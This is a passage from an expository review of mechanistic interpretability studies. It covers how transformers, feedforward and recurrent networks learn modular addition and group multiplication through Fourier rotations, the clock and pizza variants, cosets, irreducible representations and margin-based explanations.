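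A transformer that works with pictures has a similar mechanism. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer diffusion transformer, which generates images by removing noise. The letters A to W stood for the numbers modulo 23. Given pictures of two letters, the model drew the letter for their sum. The attention weights and the values contained separate waves for the two numbers at four frequencies, and the products of these waves appeared at the input to the feedforward neurons. Each letter always had the same picture, so the pictures served much the same purpose as tokens.

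### Feedforward networks

A feedforward network has no attention and no recurrence. It receives both numbers at once and passes them through layers of neurons. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, studied a version simple enough to solve by hand, with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Each neuron has a frequency, and its input weights are waves in a and b with starting points, or phases, φ₁ and φ₂. Squaring their sum gives

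(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))² = 1 + cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂) + ½ cos(2wa + 2φ₁) + ½ cos(2wb + 2φ₂)

The squaring performs the multiplication, and the second term on the right contains a + b. The other terms are by-products that the network has to cancel. Gromov sets the output weights to waves in c with phase φ₃ and requires φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. Each neuron then contributes a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)) with no phase, so these contributions reinforce one another. The by-products keep their phases, so they largely cancel when summed over many neurons with random phases. The solution is therefore approximate and improves as the network gets wider.

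This construction uses every frequency. For p = 113, that gives 56 cosines, which sum to 56 for the right answer and to −0.5 for each wrong one, so no wrong answer scores close to the right one.

Networks trained on addition modulo 97 came close to the formula. Under two optimisers, their weights were periodic and their phases clustered around the required condition. They reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula did, because training can adjust the phases instead of leaving the cancellation to chance. The match wasn't exact, since the trained weights contained some noise at other frequencies. But the comparison is unusually demanding, because the formula specifies every weight and solves the task by itself.

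Gromov found that the same weights work with activation functions other than squaring, including ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, if the network is wider. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons trained on addition modulo 23. Each neuron learned a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. The network used the same input weights for both numbers, so φ₁ and φ₂ were equal, and the output phase was twice the input phase, as Gromov's condition requires. *Assign and Add* (2026) also reports a near-perfect match between the formula and a neuron in a model trained on compositional arithmetic.

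He and colleagues also explain where the frequencies come from. At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. For a simplified version of training, they proved that these frequencies compete within the neuron, and that one with a large initial size and well-aligned phases grows fastest and becomes dominant. That would explain why networks with different seeds end up with different frequencies.

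### A recurrent network

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) applied the same kind of analysis to a network that reads the numbers one at a time. This was a plain one-layer recurrent network with a 256-dimensional hidden state and the nonlinear function tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. As before, the modulus was 113, the input was "a b =", and the training set was a random 30% of the questions. The network trained for 20,000 passes and reached zero test loss after about 4,000.

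Six frequencies contained most of the signal: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. The same six appeared in the token vectors, in the hidden state after each token and in the output weights, although the design does not force the input and output weights to match.

Rangamani then measured how many independent components each weight matrix needs to keep the accuracy at 100%. The token vectors, the input-to-state weights and the output weights needed 12 each, a cosine and a sine for each of the six frequencies. The state-to-state weights needed 32. Removing these components from the matrices reduced accuracy to 0.885%, or one in 113, which is chance. The 12 components of the output weights formed six pairs, each dominated by a single frequency.

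Those pairs made it possible to delete frequencies from the output weights, first one at a time and then cumulatively:

| Frequency removed | Accuracy without this frequency alone | Accuracy without this and all those above |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.885% |

The network still works after losing any one frequency, or both 47 and 29, but it fails with only one or two frequencies left. This pattern fits the algorithm. In exact arithmetic, frequency 20 alone would still put the right answer first, but by a margin of only 0.0015, so small errors in the network's waves would often change the top answer. Removing a single frequency raised the transformer's loss, but that doesn't show that the transformer was more fragile, because loss also measures confidence and can rise while the top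 answer stays the same.

Rangamani last tested whether the final hidden state contains the summed angle, by projecting the state onto the directions that the output weights read and fitting a combination of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) for each frequency. The relative errors ranged from 0.0033 to 0.0169. Further runs on 30% to 70% of the questions used six to eight frequencies. In these runs, the matrices that had needed 12 components always needed two components per frequency.

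The abstract algorithm is well supported in the recurrent network, with the strongest evidence at the output. In the earlier matrices, single components mix several frequencies, so deleting one frequency also weakens others. Rangamani shows that the state contains the separate angles before the addition and the summed angle after it. Gromov derived how squaring forms the necessary products, but Rangamani doesn't do this for tanh, so part of the circuit remains unexplained.

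### What the networks share

| Network | Modulus | Frequencies used | Nonlinear step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one layer | 113 | 3 to 5 across five seeds | attention weights applied to values, then ReLU neurons |
| Feedforward, squared activation | 97 | all 48 | squaring |
| Feedforward, ReLU | 23 | all 11 | ReLU |
| Recurrent, one layer | 113 | 6 to 8 across runs | tanh |

All four networks represent numbers as angles, compute the angle of the sum and score the candidate answers with cosines. They share this abstract algorithm but use different frequencies and circuits, as weak universality predicts.

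The main transformer and the recurrent network show that the same algorithm can have very different representations. Both add modulo 113, but they share no frequencies. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs, so if each network's final activations contained only its own waves, their CKA would be 0 and no linear map could translate one set of activations into the other.

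The feedforward networks seem to use more frequencies than the transformer and the recurrent network, but attention and recurrence probably have little to do with this difference. Both feedforward networks in the table receive each number through its own input unit, while the other two networks first learn a vector for each number. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that a feedforward network also uses far fewer frequencies when it has learned vectors or a second hidden layer. The training method also affects the number of frequencies. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained modulo 31 with standard backpropagation needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy, while those trained with another learning rule needed 9.3.

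*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) compared a transformer with two feedforward networks on addition modulo 97, using learned vectors in all three. The five strongest frequencies contained 98.5% of the energy in the transformer's token vectors but only about 75% in the feedforward networks. Manir and Rupa suggest that attention encourages this concentration, but the evidence is thin because they analysed one seed per network and trained the transformer with a different optimiser. They also emphasise that the transformer's frequencies differed from those of the feedforward networks, but frequencies differed just as much among the five transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained with different seeds.

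### Architectures that nobody has taken apart on this task

The evidence on recurrent networks comes from a single study of one simple design. No published work appears to have reverse-engineered an LSTM, a GRU or Mamba on modular addition. The CKA comparison of recurrent networks and Transformers included modular arithmetic but didn't identify an algorithm. The task also makes little use of recurrence, because a network adding two numbers has to combine its state with a new number only once. The result therefore can't show how a recurrent network would handle a long sum.

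There appears to be no such account of a convolutional network either. Studies of grokking tend to use convolutional networks for images and other networks for arithmetic. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026), for example, trains a convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits and a feedforward network to add modulo 113.

The feedforward result also applies to the simplest convolutional design. A filter with a two-token window computes a weighted sum of a and b. If the network then squares that sum and takes its output at the second token, it computes the same function as Gromov's network, with the same weights to train. This argument doesn't extend to deeper convolutional networks. Gromov speculates that, on tasks with a hierarchical structure, they might use wavelets, which are short, localised waves, instead of waves that run around the whole circle.

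## Are the variants of the modular addition solution one algorithm?

A network that represents numbers as angles still has to combine two points on a circle into one, which it can do in more than one way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two methods and treated them as different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues replied that both are versions of a single algorithm. The disagreement is partly about what happens inside the networks and partly about how detailed a description of an algorithm should be.

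### Clock and pizza

Nanda and colleagues found the clock method, which multiplies coordinates to get the point at the summed angle. Attention does part of the multiplication.

The pizza averages the two points instead. For 9 + 5 modulo 12 at frequency 1, the points are at 270° and 150°. Their midpoint is at 210°, halfway between the centre and the edge. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is 60° after a full turn, the angle for 2. In general, the midpoint is

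cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The sum 1 + 1 also equals 2, but its midpoint is at 30°, directly opposite 210°. Doubling either angle gives 60°, so the midpoints for each answer lie on a line through the centre. The region around that line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

Doubling an angle doesn't require multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The two methods give these scores to a candidate answer c:

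clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It halves every score for 9 + 5, and it is zero for 4 + 10 because the two points are opposite, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint for 3 + 9 is also the centre, so this frequency can't distinguish 3 + 9 from 4 + 10, although the answers are 0 and 2. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite points, but nearly opposite ones still produce weak scores. Pizza networks compensate by using several frequencies.

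Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In some of them they replaced learned attention with uniform attention, which gives a and b the same weight whatever the numbers are. Their main example with uniform attention used the pizza, and their main example with learned attention used the clock. They distinguished the two with two measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Uniform attention | Learned attention |
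|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | how a score responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b (1 means identically) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, relative to all pairs (0 means not at all) | 0.17 | 0.85 |

When they kept only one circle of the token vectors in the uniform-attention network, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

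Zhong and colleagues then mixed learned and uniform attention in different proportions. Networks with more learned attention tended to use the clock method and those with less tended to use the pizza method, with a sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to use the clock. But attention doesn't fully determine the method. After several tries, they obtained a very wide transformer with fully learned attention that met their criteria for a pizza.

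### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues call a neuron simple if its input is the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* at the same frequency, and its output weights form a wave that satisfies the phase condition Gromov derived. They argue that networks use these neurons to carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact theorem splits a problem modulo 12 into one modulo 3 and one modulo 4. The answer to 9 + 5 has remainder 2 in both. Modulo 3, that leaves 2, 5, 8 and 11 as possible answers, and modulo 4 it leaves 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both sets. These evenly spaced sets are called cosets, and cosines can represent them. A cosine of frequency 4 that peaks at 2 also peaks at 5, 8 and 11, and one of frequency 3 that peaks at 2 also peaks at 6 and 10. Their sum is highest at 2, where both peak.

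A prime modulus can't be split this way, but waves still pick out sets that are nearly evenly spaced. With modulus 7 and frequency 2, a cosine that peaks at 0 would peak again at 3.5, between 3 and 4:

| Number | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

A ReLU applied to this cosine is active only at 3, 0 and 4. These numbers form an approximate coset, meaning the neuron responds to them similarly but not identically. The table lists the numbers in steps of 4, the inverse of the frequency (2 × 4 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7). In this order, the wave rises and falls once around the circle, and an approximate coset is any run of neighbours.

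Each frequency favours a different approximate coset around the right answer. When the network adds the scores, only the right answer is at the peak of every wave. McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies this takes. If a network uses m random frequencies for modulus n, the right answer leads by more than δm with probability at least ρ when

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

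For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.156, this reduces to m > ln n, where ln n is about 4 for modulus 59 and 8.5 for modulus 4,999. The derivation uses several approximations, but the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, up to moduli of several thousand.

They also replaced neurons with fitted waves in feedforward networks and transformers of one to four layers. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. In the feedforward networks, the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* was enough at every layer. Transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b* after the first layer.

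### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, compared the clock and the pizza more directly. They trained four kinds of network on addition modulo 59: transformers with learned attention, transformers with uniform attention, feedforward networks that add the vectors for a and b, and feedforward networks that concatenate them, which gives each vector its own weights. They then grouped the neurons in the first feedforward layer by frequency and examined their values before the ReLU.

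Let θₐ and θ_b be the angles for the two numbers. If both waves in a neuron have the same phase φ, then

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ

Neurons with different phases therefore all depend on the same two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. These quantities fill a disc when plotted for every pair of numbers. If the two phases are unrelated, the neurons depend on four quantities, cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b and sin θ_b, which place the pairs on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together maps the torus onto the disc.

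The clock, the pizza and the network that adds its vectors all had the disc. In each, two principal components, the directions of greatest variation, explained more than 99% of the variation. In the concatenating network, four components each explained about 25%, as expected for a torus. The clock and pizza examples were trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock doesn't arise in practice and that all four kinds of network compute the same map from a torus to a circle, some by way of a disc.

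The clock and the pizza share the disc, but that doesn't show they are the same algorithm. Halving a midpoint's distance from the centre also halves its input to every neuron. Without biases, which are constants added before the ReLU, this halves the neurons' outputs too, so scores computed from the disc must shrink as a and b move apart. The scores shrink much less in Zhong's clock. Either its biases compensate or it uses something outside the disc, and the remaining 1% of the variation could matter despite its size.

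Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report a likely source of the difference between transformers with learned and uniform attention. With learned attention, some first-layer neurons also contain a wave in a + b, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. Their comparison of gradient symmetricity also separates the two kinds of transformer. By a standard measure of the distance between distributions, learned and uniform attention were 0.78 apart, while uniform attention and concatenation were 1.35 apart. So the clock seems to be mostly a pizza in its first layer, with some multiplication from attention. Zhong and colleagues had seen a related pattern in a network with learned attention, whose scores were pizza-like early in training and gradually became less so.

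The largest difference was between two feedforward networks without attention. Whether a network adds or concatenates its inputs affected the geometry more than whether it learned its attention.

### What the shared template rules out

A shared template is evidence of a shared algorithm only if a network could solve the task without fitting the template. Approximate cosets are a weak test by themselves. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every wave-shaped neuron is active on an approximate coset, so any network with wave-shaped neurons will fit this part of the template.

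The coset test would also accept an algorithm that uses no rotation. A network could store each number as a length, compute the ordinary sum a + b, and subtract 59 if the result is 59 or more. One layer of ReLU neurons can do this if each neuron switches on when a + b passes some threshold. For a fixed b, such a neuron is active on consecutive values of a, which form an approximate coset with a step of 1. But its input increases linearly with a, and the best-fitting single wave explains only about 61% of the variation in a linear function, so the wave-fitting test would reject this network.

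The coset test rules out most forms of memorisation. For modulus 59, fewer than 100,000 of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of numbers are approximate cosets, so a neuron that had memorised an arbitrary list of numbers would almost certainly fail the test.

The task allows more solutions than networks usually learn. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for an odd prime modulus, a ReLU network with random phases can use any nonzero frequencies and still give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. The task therefore doesn't require a logarithmic number of frequencies. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that sufficiently wide networks can also use square waves, which jump between two values. Since the task requires neither smooth waves nor a particular number of frequencies, it doesn't by itself explain why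 trained neurons so often resemble cosines.

Some of the other evidence for McCracken and colleagues' theory is a weaker test of it, because they count opposite results as strong support. With modulus 66, all the architectures favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. With modulus 91, which also has exact cosets, feedforward networks trained from 100,000 random seeds showed no such preference. McCracken and colleagues count the second result as support because the networks behaved as they did with the prime modulus 89.

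Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, had token vectors that formed nearly perfect circles. Others formed lines or more complicated curves. McCracken and colleagues explain the curves as plots of one frequency against another. This can't fully explain why networks failed Zhong's criterion, because it scores each principal component separately, and a pure wave passes whatever it is plotted against. The failing components may simply blend several frequencies, which can happen when the frequencies are about equally strong, but some of these networks could be using another algorithm.

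Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm therefore depends on which intermediate results count as steps. Both fit the three broad steps of the rotation algorithm, but they differ if the midpoint counts as a step. The description that includes the midpoint also predicts errors that the broader one doesn't. With only one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for particular values of a − b, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

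McCracken and colleagues claim universality only for feedforward networks and transformers, and the study of discs and tori doesn't include recurrent or convolutional networks. The simplest convolutional network should form a torus, because a two-token filter is equivalent to a feedforward network with separate weights for a and b. A recurrent network also applies different weights to its old state and to the new number, but the first number has already passed through a nonlinear function by then, so the torus may be distorted or absent. Rangamani found the expected waves in a recurrent network but didn't check whether they form a disc or a torus.

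### Algorithmic cores

The tests so far look for waves because researchers expected to find them. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) uses a method that doesn't specify the algorithm in advance. It finds the directions along which a network's activations vary strongly between inputs and strongly affect the output. These directions form a core if keeping only them preserves the network's performance and removing them reduces it to near chance.

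Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53. Compact cores formed when the networks began to generalise, after about 800 passes through the training data. Schiffman fitted a matrix that predicts how the core's state changes when the sum increases by 1. A matrix that rotates the state has eigenvalues of size 1, so applying it repeatedly neither shrinks nor enlarges the state. Before generalisation, the eigenvalues were mostly smaller than 1 in size. At generalisation, their sizes moved to 1 in all three networks, but the rotations differed between networks.

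Eigenvalues of size 1 are weaker evidence of rotation than they seem. Suppose the core has one state for each sum, and the operator moves each state exactly to the next. After 53 steps every state is back where it started, so all the eigenvalues must have size 1. This holds even for a lookup table with a separate direction for every sum. The core's number of dimensions is more informative, because a lookup table would need 52 once the average is removed, while the cores had about 15 soon after generalisation, enough for at most seven rotations.

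When training continued to 20,000 passes with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the cores grew to about 50 dimensions and approached the maximum of 26 rotations. They stayed small if Schiffman turned weight decay off after generalisation. The penalty depends on the squares of the weights, so spreading the same total strength over more frequencies lowers it. For example, two equally useful frequencies at half strength give a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, compared with 1 for a single frequency at full strength.

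This growth limits what the logarithmic rule can predict. The rule would suggest that about four frequencies are enough for modulus 53, but the number a transformer ends up using also depends on how long it trains and under what penalty. Two networks with the same architecture can differ in this number as much as a transformer and a one-layer feedforward network do.

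## Multiplying elements of a group: representations, cosets and why training finds them

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks in which a network learns a rule for combining any two elements of a finite set. When the rule meets a few conditions, the elements form a group. Mathematicians can list the building blocks of any finite group, so researchers can check both whether two networks share a method and which building blocks each network uses.

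### The six permutations of three objects

A group's rule for combining elements, usually written as multiplication, has three properties. Regrouping a product doesn't change it, so (ab)c = a(bc). An identity element leaves every element unchanged. Each element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo 12 form a group under addition, in which the identity is 0 and the inverse of 5 is 7.

The six ways to rearrange three objects in places 1, 2 and 3 form another group, S₃. The identity leaves the objects where they are, three swaps each exchange two of them, and two cycles move all three. The forward cycle moves the objects from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the backward cycle reverses this. The product ab means applying b first, then a. Unlike in addition, the order matters. If s swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and t swaps those in places 2 and 3, then st is the forward cycle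 but ts is the backward one.

A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. S₃ has three irreducible representations:

- The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation.
- The sign representation assigns 1 to the identity and the cycles, which are even permutations, and −1 to the swaps, which are odd.
- The standard representation puts the three places at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each cycle becomes a rotation by 120° and each swap a reflection, all written as 2 × 2 matrices.

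In modular addition, each frequency gives an irreducible representation that turns the number a into a rotation by the angle w × a.

Cosets are another way to break up a group. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the identity and t, the two permutations in S₃ that leave place 1 alone. Multiplying each element of a subgroup by a fixed element of the group gives a coset. The three cosets of this subgroup sort the permutations by where they send the object in place 1 if the fixed element is on the left, and by which object ends up in place 1 if it is on the right. The evenly spaced sets from the Chinese remainder theorem are also cosets.

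### Matrices and traces

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks multiply group elements in three steps:

1. Turn a and b into their matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b), in some representation ρ.
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

For the right candidate, the final matrix is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. The scores for st in S₃ are:

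| Candidate | Standard | Sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward cycle (right) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Identity or backward cycle | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any swap | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The sign representation alone gives the same score to all three even permutations, but it increases the right answer's lead over the next-highest score when the network also uses the standard representation. For modular addition, the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the rotation algorithm is a special case.

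The main test used a feedforward network with one hidden layer, trained on S₅, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. Its input and output weights used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions. Sixteen of these held the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices in the standard representation, and one held the sign. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 119 worked with the standard representation, 7 with the sign, and 2 were never active. The traces of the two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Removing the standard representation of the product ab from the neurons' activations raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the separate terms for a and b had no effect.

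Chughtai and colleagues then trained feedforward networks and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination. The groups were modular addition with moduli 113 and 118, the rotations and reflections of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, S₅, S₆ and the even permutations of five objects. For every group and both architectures, the representations a network used explained on average at least 93% of the variation in its input and output weights. Removing the algorithm's terms always raised the average loss above 5.

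Keeping only those terms lowered the loss on the three permutation groups, as expected if everything else is noise. On modular addition it raised the loss (from almost zero to 0.26 for transformers with modulus 118), so the fitted terms leave out something those networks use.

This is good evidence for weak universality across the two architectures. The evidence against strong universality comes mainly from variation between seeds. In 50 runs on S₅ with the same feedforward design, networks most often used the sign and standard representations, but some used different representations or a larger number of them. Transformers consistently used fewer representations than feedforward networks. This may not be due to attention, because the feedforward networks had separate input weights for a and b, while the transformers used one set of token vectors for both.

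### Tests for cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the feedforward experiment and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. In nearly all neurons, each input's contribution was almost constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

They argue that these neurons test where the product sends each object. To check whether ab sends place 1 to place 3, a network can compare the place b sends 1 to with the place a sends to 3. The product sends 1 to 3 only if these two places are the same. The network can give the three possible places the values 2, 0 and −2, then subtract the value for b from the value for a. The result is zero if the places match.

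In the product st, t fixes place 1, whose value is 2, and s fixes place 3, whose value is −2. The difference, −4, is not zero, so st does not send 1 to 3. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative differences, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, the output weights lower the scores of all candidates that send 1 to 3. Nine such tests identify any permutation in S₃, and 25 identify any in S₅.

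Stander and colleagues checked this account by changing the trained networks:

| Change | Mean accuracy on S₅ |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the input weights for a and b | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The last change also reduced the loss from about 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻¹². This fits the coset account, because a single neuron can detect any nonzero difference by taking an absolute value. Removing every neuron that didn't concentrate on cosets left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks.

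They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They think the scores resemble traces because the network counts how many cosets ab shares with each candidate c. In S₃, this count is the number of items that ab and c send to the same position. It is 3 if c is the right answer, 1 if the two differ by a swap, and 0 if they differ by a three-cycle. Each count is one more than the corresponding trace in the standard representation (2, 0 or −1). Adding 1 to every score doesn't change the network's answer, so we can't tell from the scores alone which method it uses.

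### One circuit behind both descriptions

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both sides had correctly described individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. Their explanation adds what they call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange. In the standard representation of S₃, the three corners of the triangle form a ρ-set. For S₅, the corresponding set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

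The values 2, 0 and −2 in the coset test can be read as the positions of the triangle's corners along a fixed direction. Each value depends only on which corner a permutation selects, so the values are constant on cosets. They are also combinations of entries from one irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they come from a ρ-set in this way.

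The ρ-set also determines the output weights. In S₃, each active neuron tests whether the product sends some place i to some place j. It subtracts its activation from every candidate that does so and adds half of it to all the others. For st, three of the nine tests are active:

| Test | Activation |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 to 2 | 2 |

The right answer sends 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, so it receives half of every activation and scores 4 in total. The swap t sends 3 to 2, so it scores 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. The swap s also scores 1, and the other three candidates score −2. Each test needs only one neuron here because every permutation other than the identity raises the value at some place. Every wrong candidate therefore fails at least one active test.

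These scores are similar to traces, but the trace gives all three swaps equal scores, while this circuit scores one swap lower than the other two. The trace would explain 80% of the variation in the circuit's scores. Circuits like this could therefore produce scores that correlate strongly with traces without calculating a trace.

The size of the ρ-set also helps explain why some representations appear more often than others. S₅ has two faithful representations of dimension four, meaning that each gives every permutation a different matrix. The smallest ρ-set for the standard one has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons. Ranking representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set matches the order in which Chughtai and colleagues' networks favoured them, but ranking them by dimension does not. Networks tend to use the representations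 that need fewer neurons, so the differences between seeds are not purely arbitrary.

### What a proof of accuracy adds

The interventions that supported the coset account are weak evidence, because when Wu and colleagues applied them to a network for which that account could not be correct, the results also appeared to support it. Neither ablations nor interventions show that an explanation covers everything that affects the network's answers.

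Wu and colleagues therefore converted each explanation into a proof of the network's accuracy. They used the explanation to build an idealised network, calculated how far the right answer's score leads the next highest, and found an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead. If the lead is 3 and can shrink by at most 2, the real network must be right. They counted the input pairs for which this holds to get the accuracy they could prove.

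A program could instead check all 14,400 pairs of permutations without any explanation, so an explanation is useful only if it shortens the proof. In an exact ρ-set circuit, the lead is the same for every pair, so one run is enough to check the idealised network. The ρ-set proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them and guaranteed nothing for about half, although every network was almost perfectly accurate. Many of the failures had identifiable causes. In some networks, the direction that gives the corners their values varied between neurons, and others lacked neurons for some of the tests. Proofs based on the coset account alone guaranteed nothing for any network.

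A successful proof is strong evidence for the explanation, because parts of the network that the explanation leaves out would widen the possible difference and weaken the guarantee. A failed proof is less informative, since the researchers may have overestimated that difference. But the identified failures show that networks with the same design and task can have different circuits, even though all 100 had neurons that fit both the representation and the coset descriptions.

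### Multiplying numbers in transformers

Stander et al. and Wu et al. studied only feedforward networks. Evidence about transformers also comes from multiplication modulo a prime, which earlier researchers thought required a dense mixture of all frequencies. Nguyen (2026) showed in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that they reached that conclusion because they had listed the numbers in the wrong order.

Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 113 and arranged its neurons' activations by exponent. In that order, 496 of the 512 neurons each had a single dominant frequency, while none did in numerical order. The network used four main frequencies, and the same mechanism appeared with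 about 80% of the random seeds. A comparison that used only numerical order would have wrongly suggested that addition and multiplication need different algorithms.

A group requires every element to have an inverse, which fails for multiplication modulo a composite number. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both equal 12, so nothing can undo multiplication by 3. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found that a one-layer transformer can still use the method on parts of the task. They sorted the numbers by the largest factor they share with the modulus. Modulo 15, one such class is 3, 6, 9 and 12, which form a group with 6 as its identity. In a transformer trained modulo 165, a few frequencies explained over 94% of the variation in token vectors within each of the larger classes. This evidence comes mainly from one seed, but it suggests that representations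 can be useful even when the whole task isn't a group.

### Why the largest margin favours representations

Networks with different weights may learn representations because training favours the same kind of solution in all of them. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, studied a network's margin, the smallest lead the right answer has on any input. Scaling up all the weights can increase the margin without changing the method, so the comparison is between networks with weights of the same total size. An earlier theorem shows that when the penalty on large weights is very small, the best solution to the training problem has close to the largest possible margin.

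In modular addition, a neuron has one set of weights for a, one for b and one for the candidate answers. If the phases match, its useful contribution at each frequency is the product of that frequency's strengths in the three sets. The squared strengths in each set must add up to 1, so a neuron with all its strength at one frequency contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If each set divides its strength equally between two frequencies, each strength is 1/√2 and the total contribution is 2 × (1/√2)³, or about 0.71. Mixing frequencies in one neuron therefore reduces its useful contribution for the same total squared weight.

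Morwani and colleagues proved that, for a prime modulus p and at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, every solution with the largest margin has one frequency per neuron and uses every frequency in at least one neuron. For S₅ and other groups with real representations, irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. Networks without this structure can also classify every input correctly, but with a smaller margin.

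The proof assumes one hidden layer, neurons that square their input, no biases and training on every possible pair. It also measures weight size by adding the cubes of the neurons' sizes, whereas ordinary weight decay adds the squares. The prediction that every frequency appears holds for Gromov's squared network, but not for the transformers and recurrent network that used three to eight frequencies. The theorem describes the best solution but doesn't prove that training will find it.

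### What symmetry requires

In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) derived representations from symmetry instead of training. They considered networks whose output stays the same when a group element transforms the input, such as an image classifier unaffected by rotation. In the models they studied, transforming the input has the same effect as applying the inverse transformation to the weights, so the transformed weights compute the same function as the original ones.

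The theorem then assumes that if two sets of weights compute the same function and their units match in size, the weights differ only by a rotation or similar operation within each unit. Each group element must therefore act on a unit's weights as such an operation. This assignment of operations to group elements is a representation. If the weights in each unit are also varied enough, the representation is irreducible.

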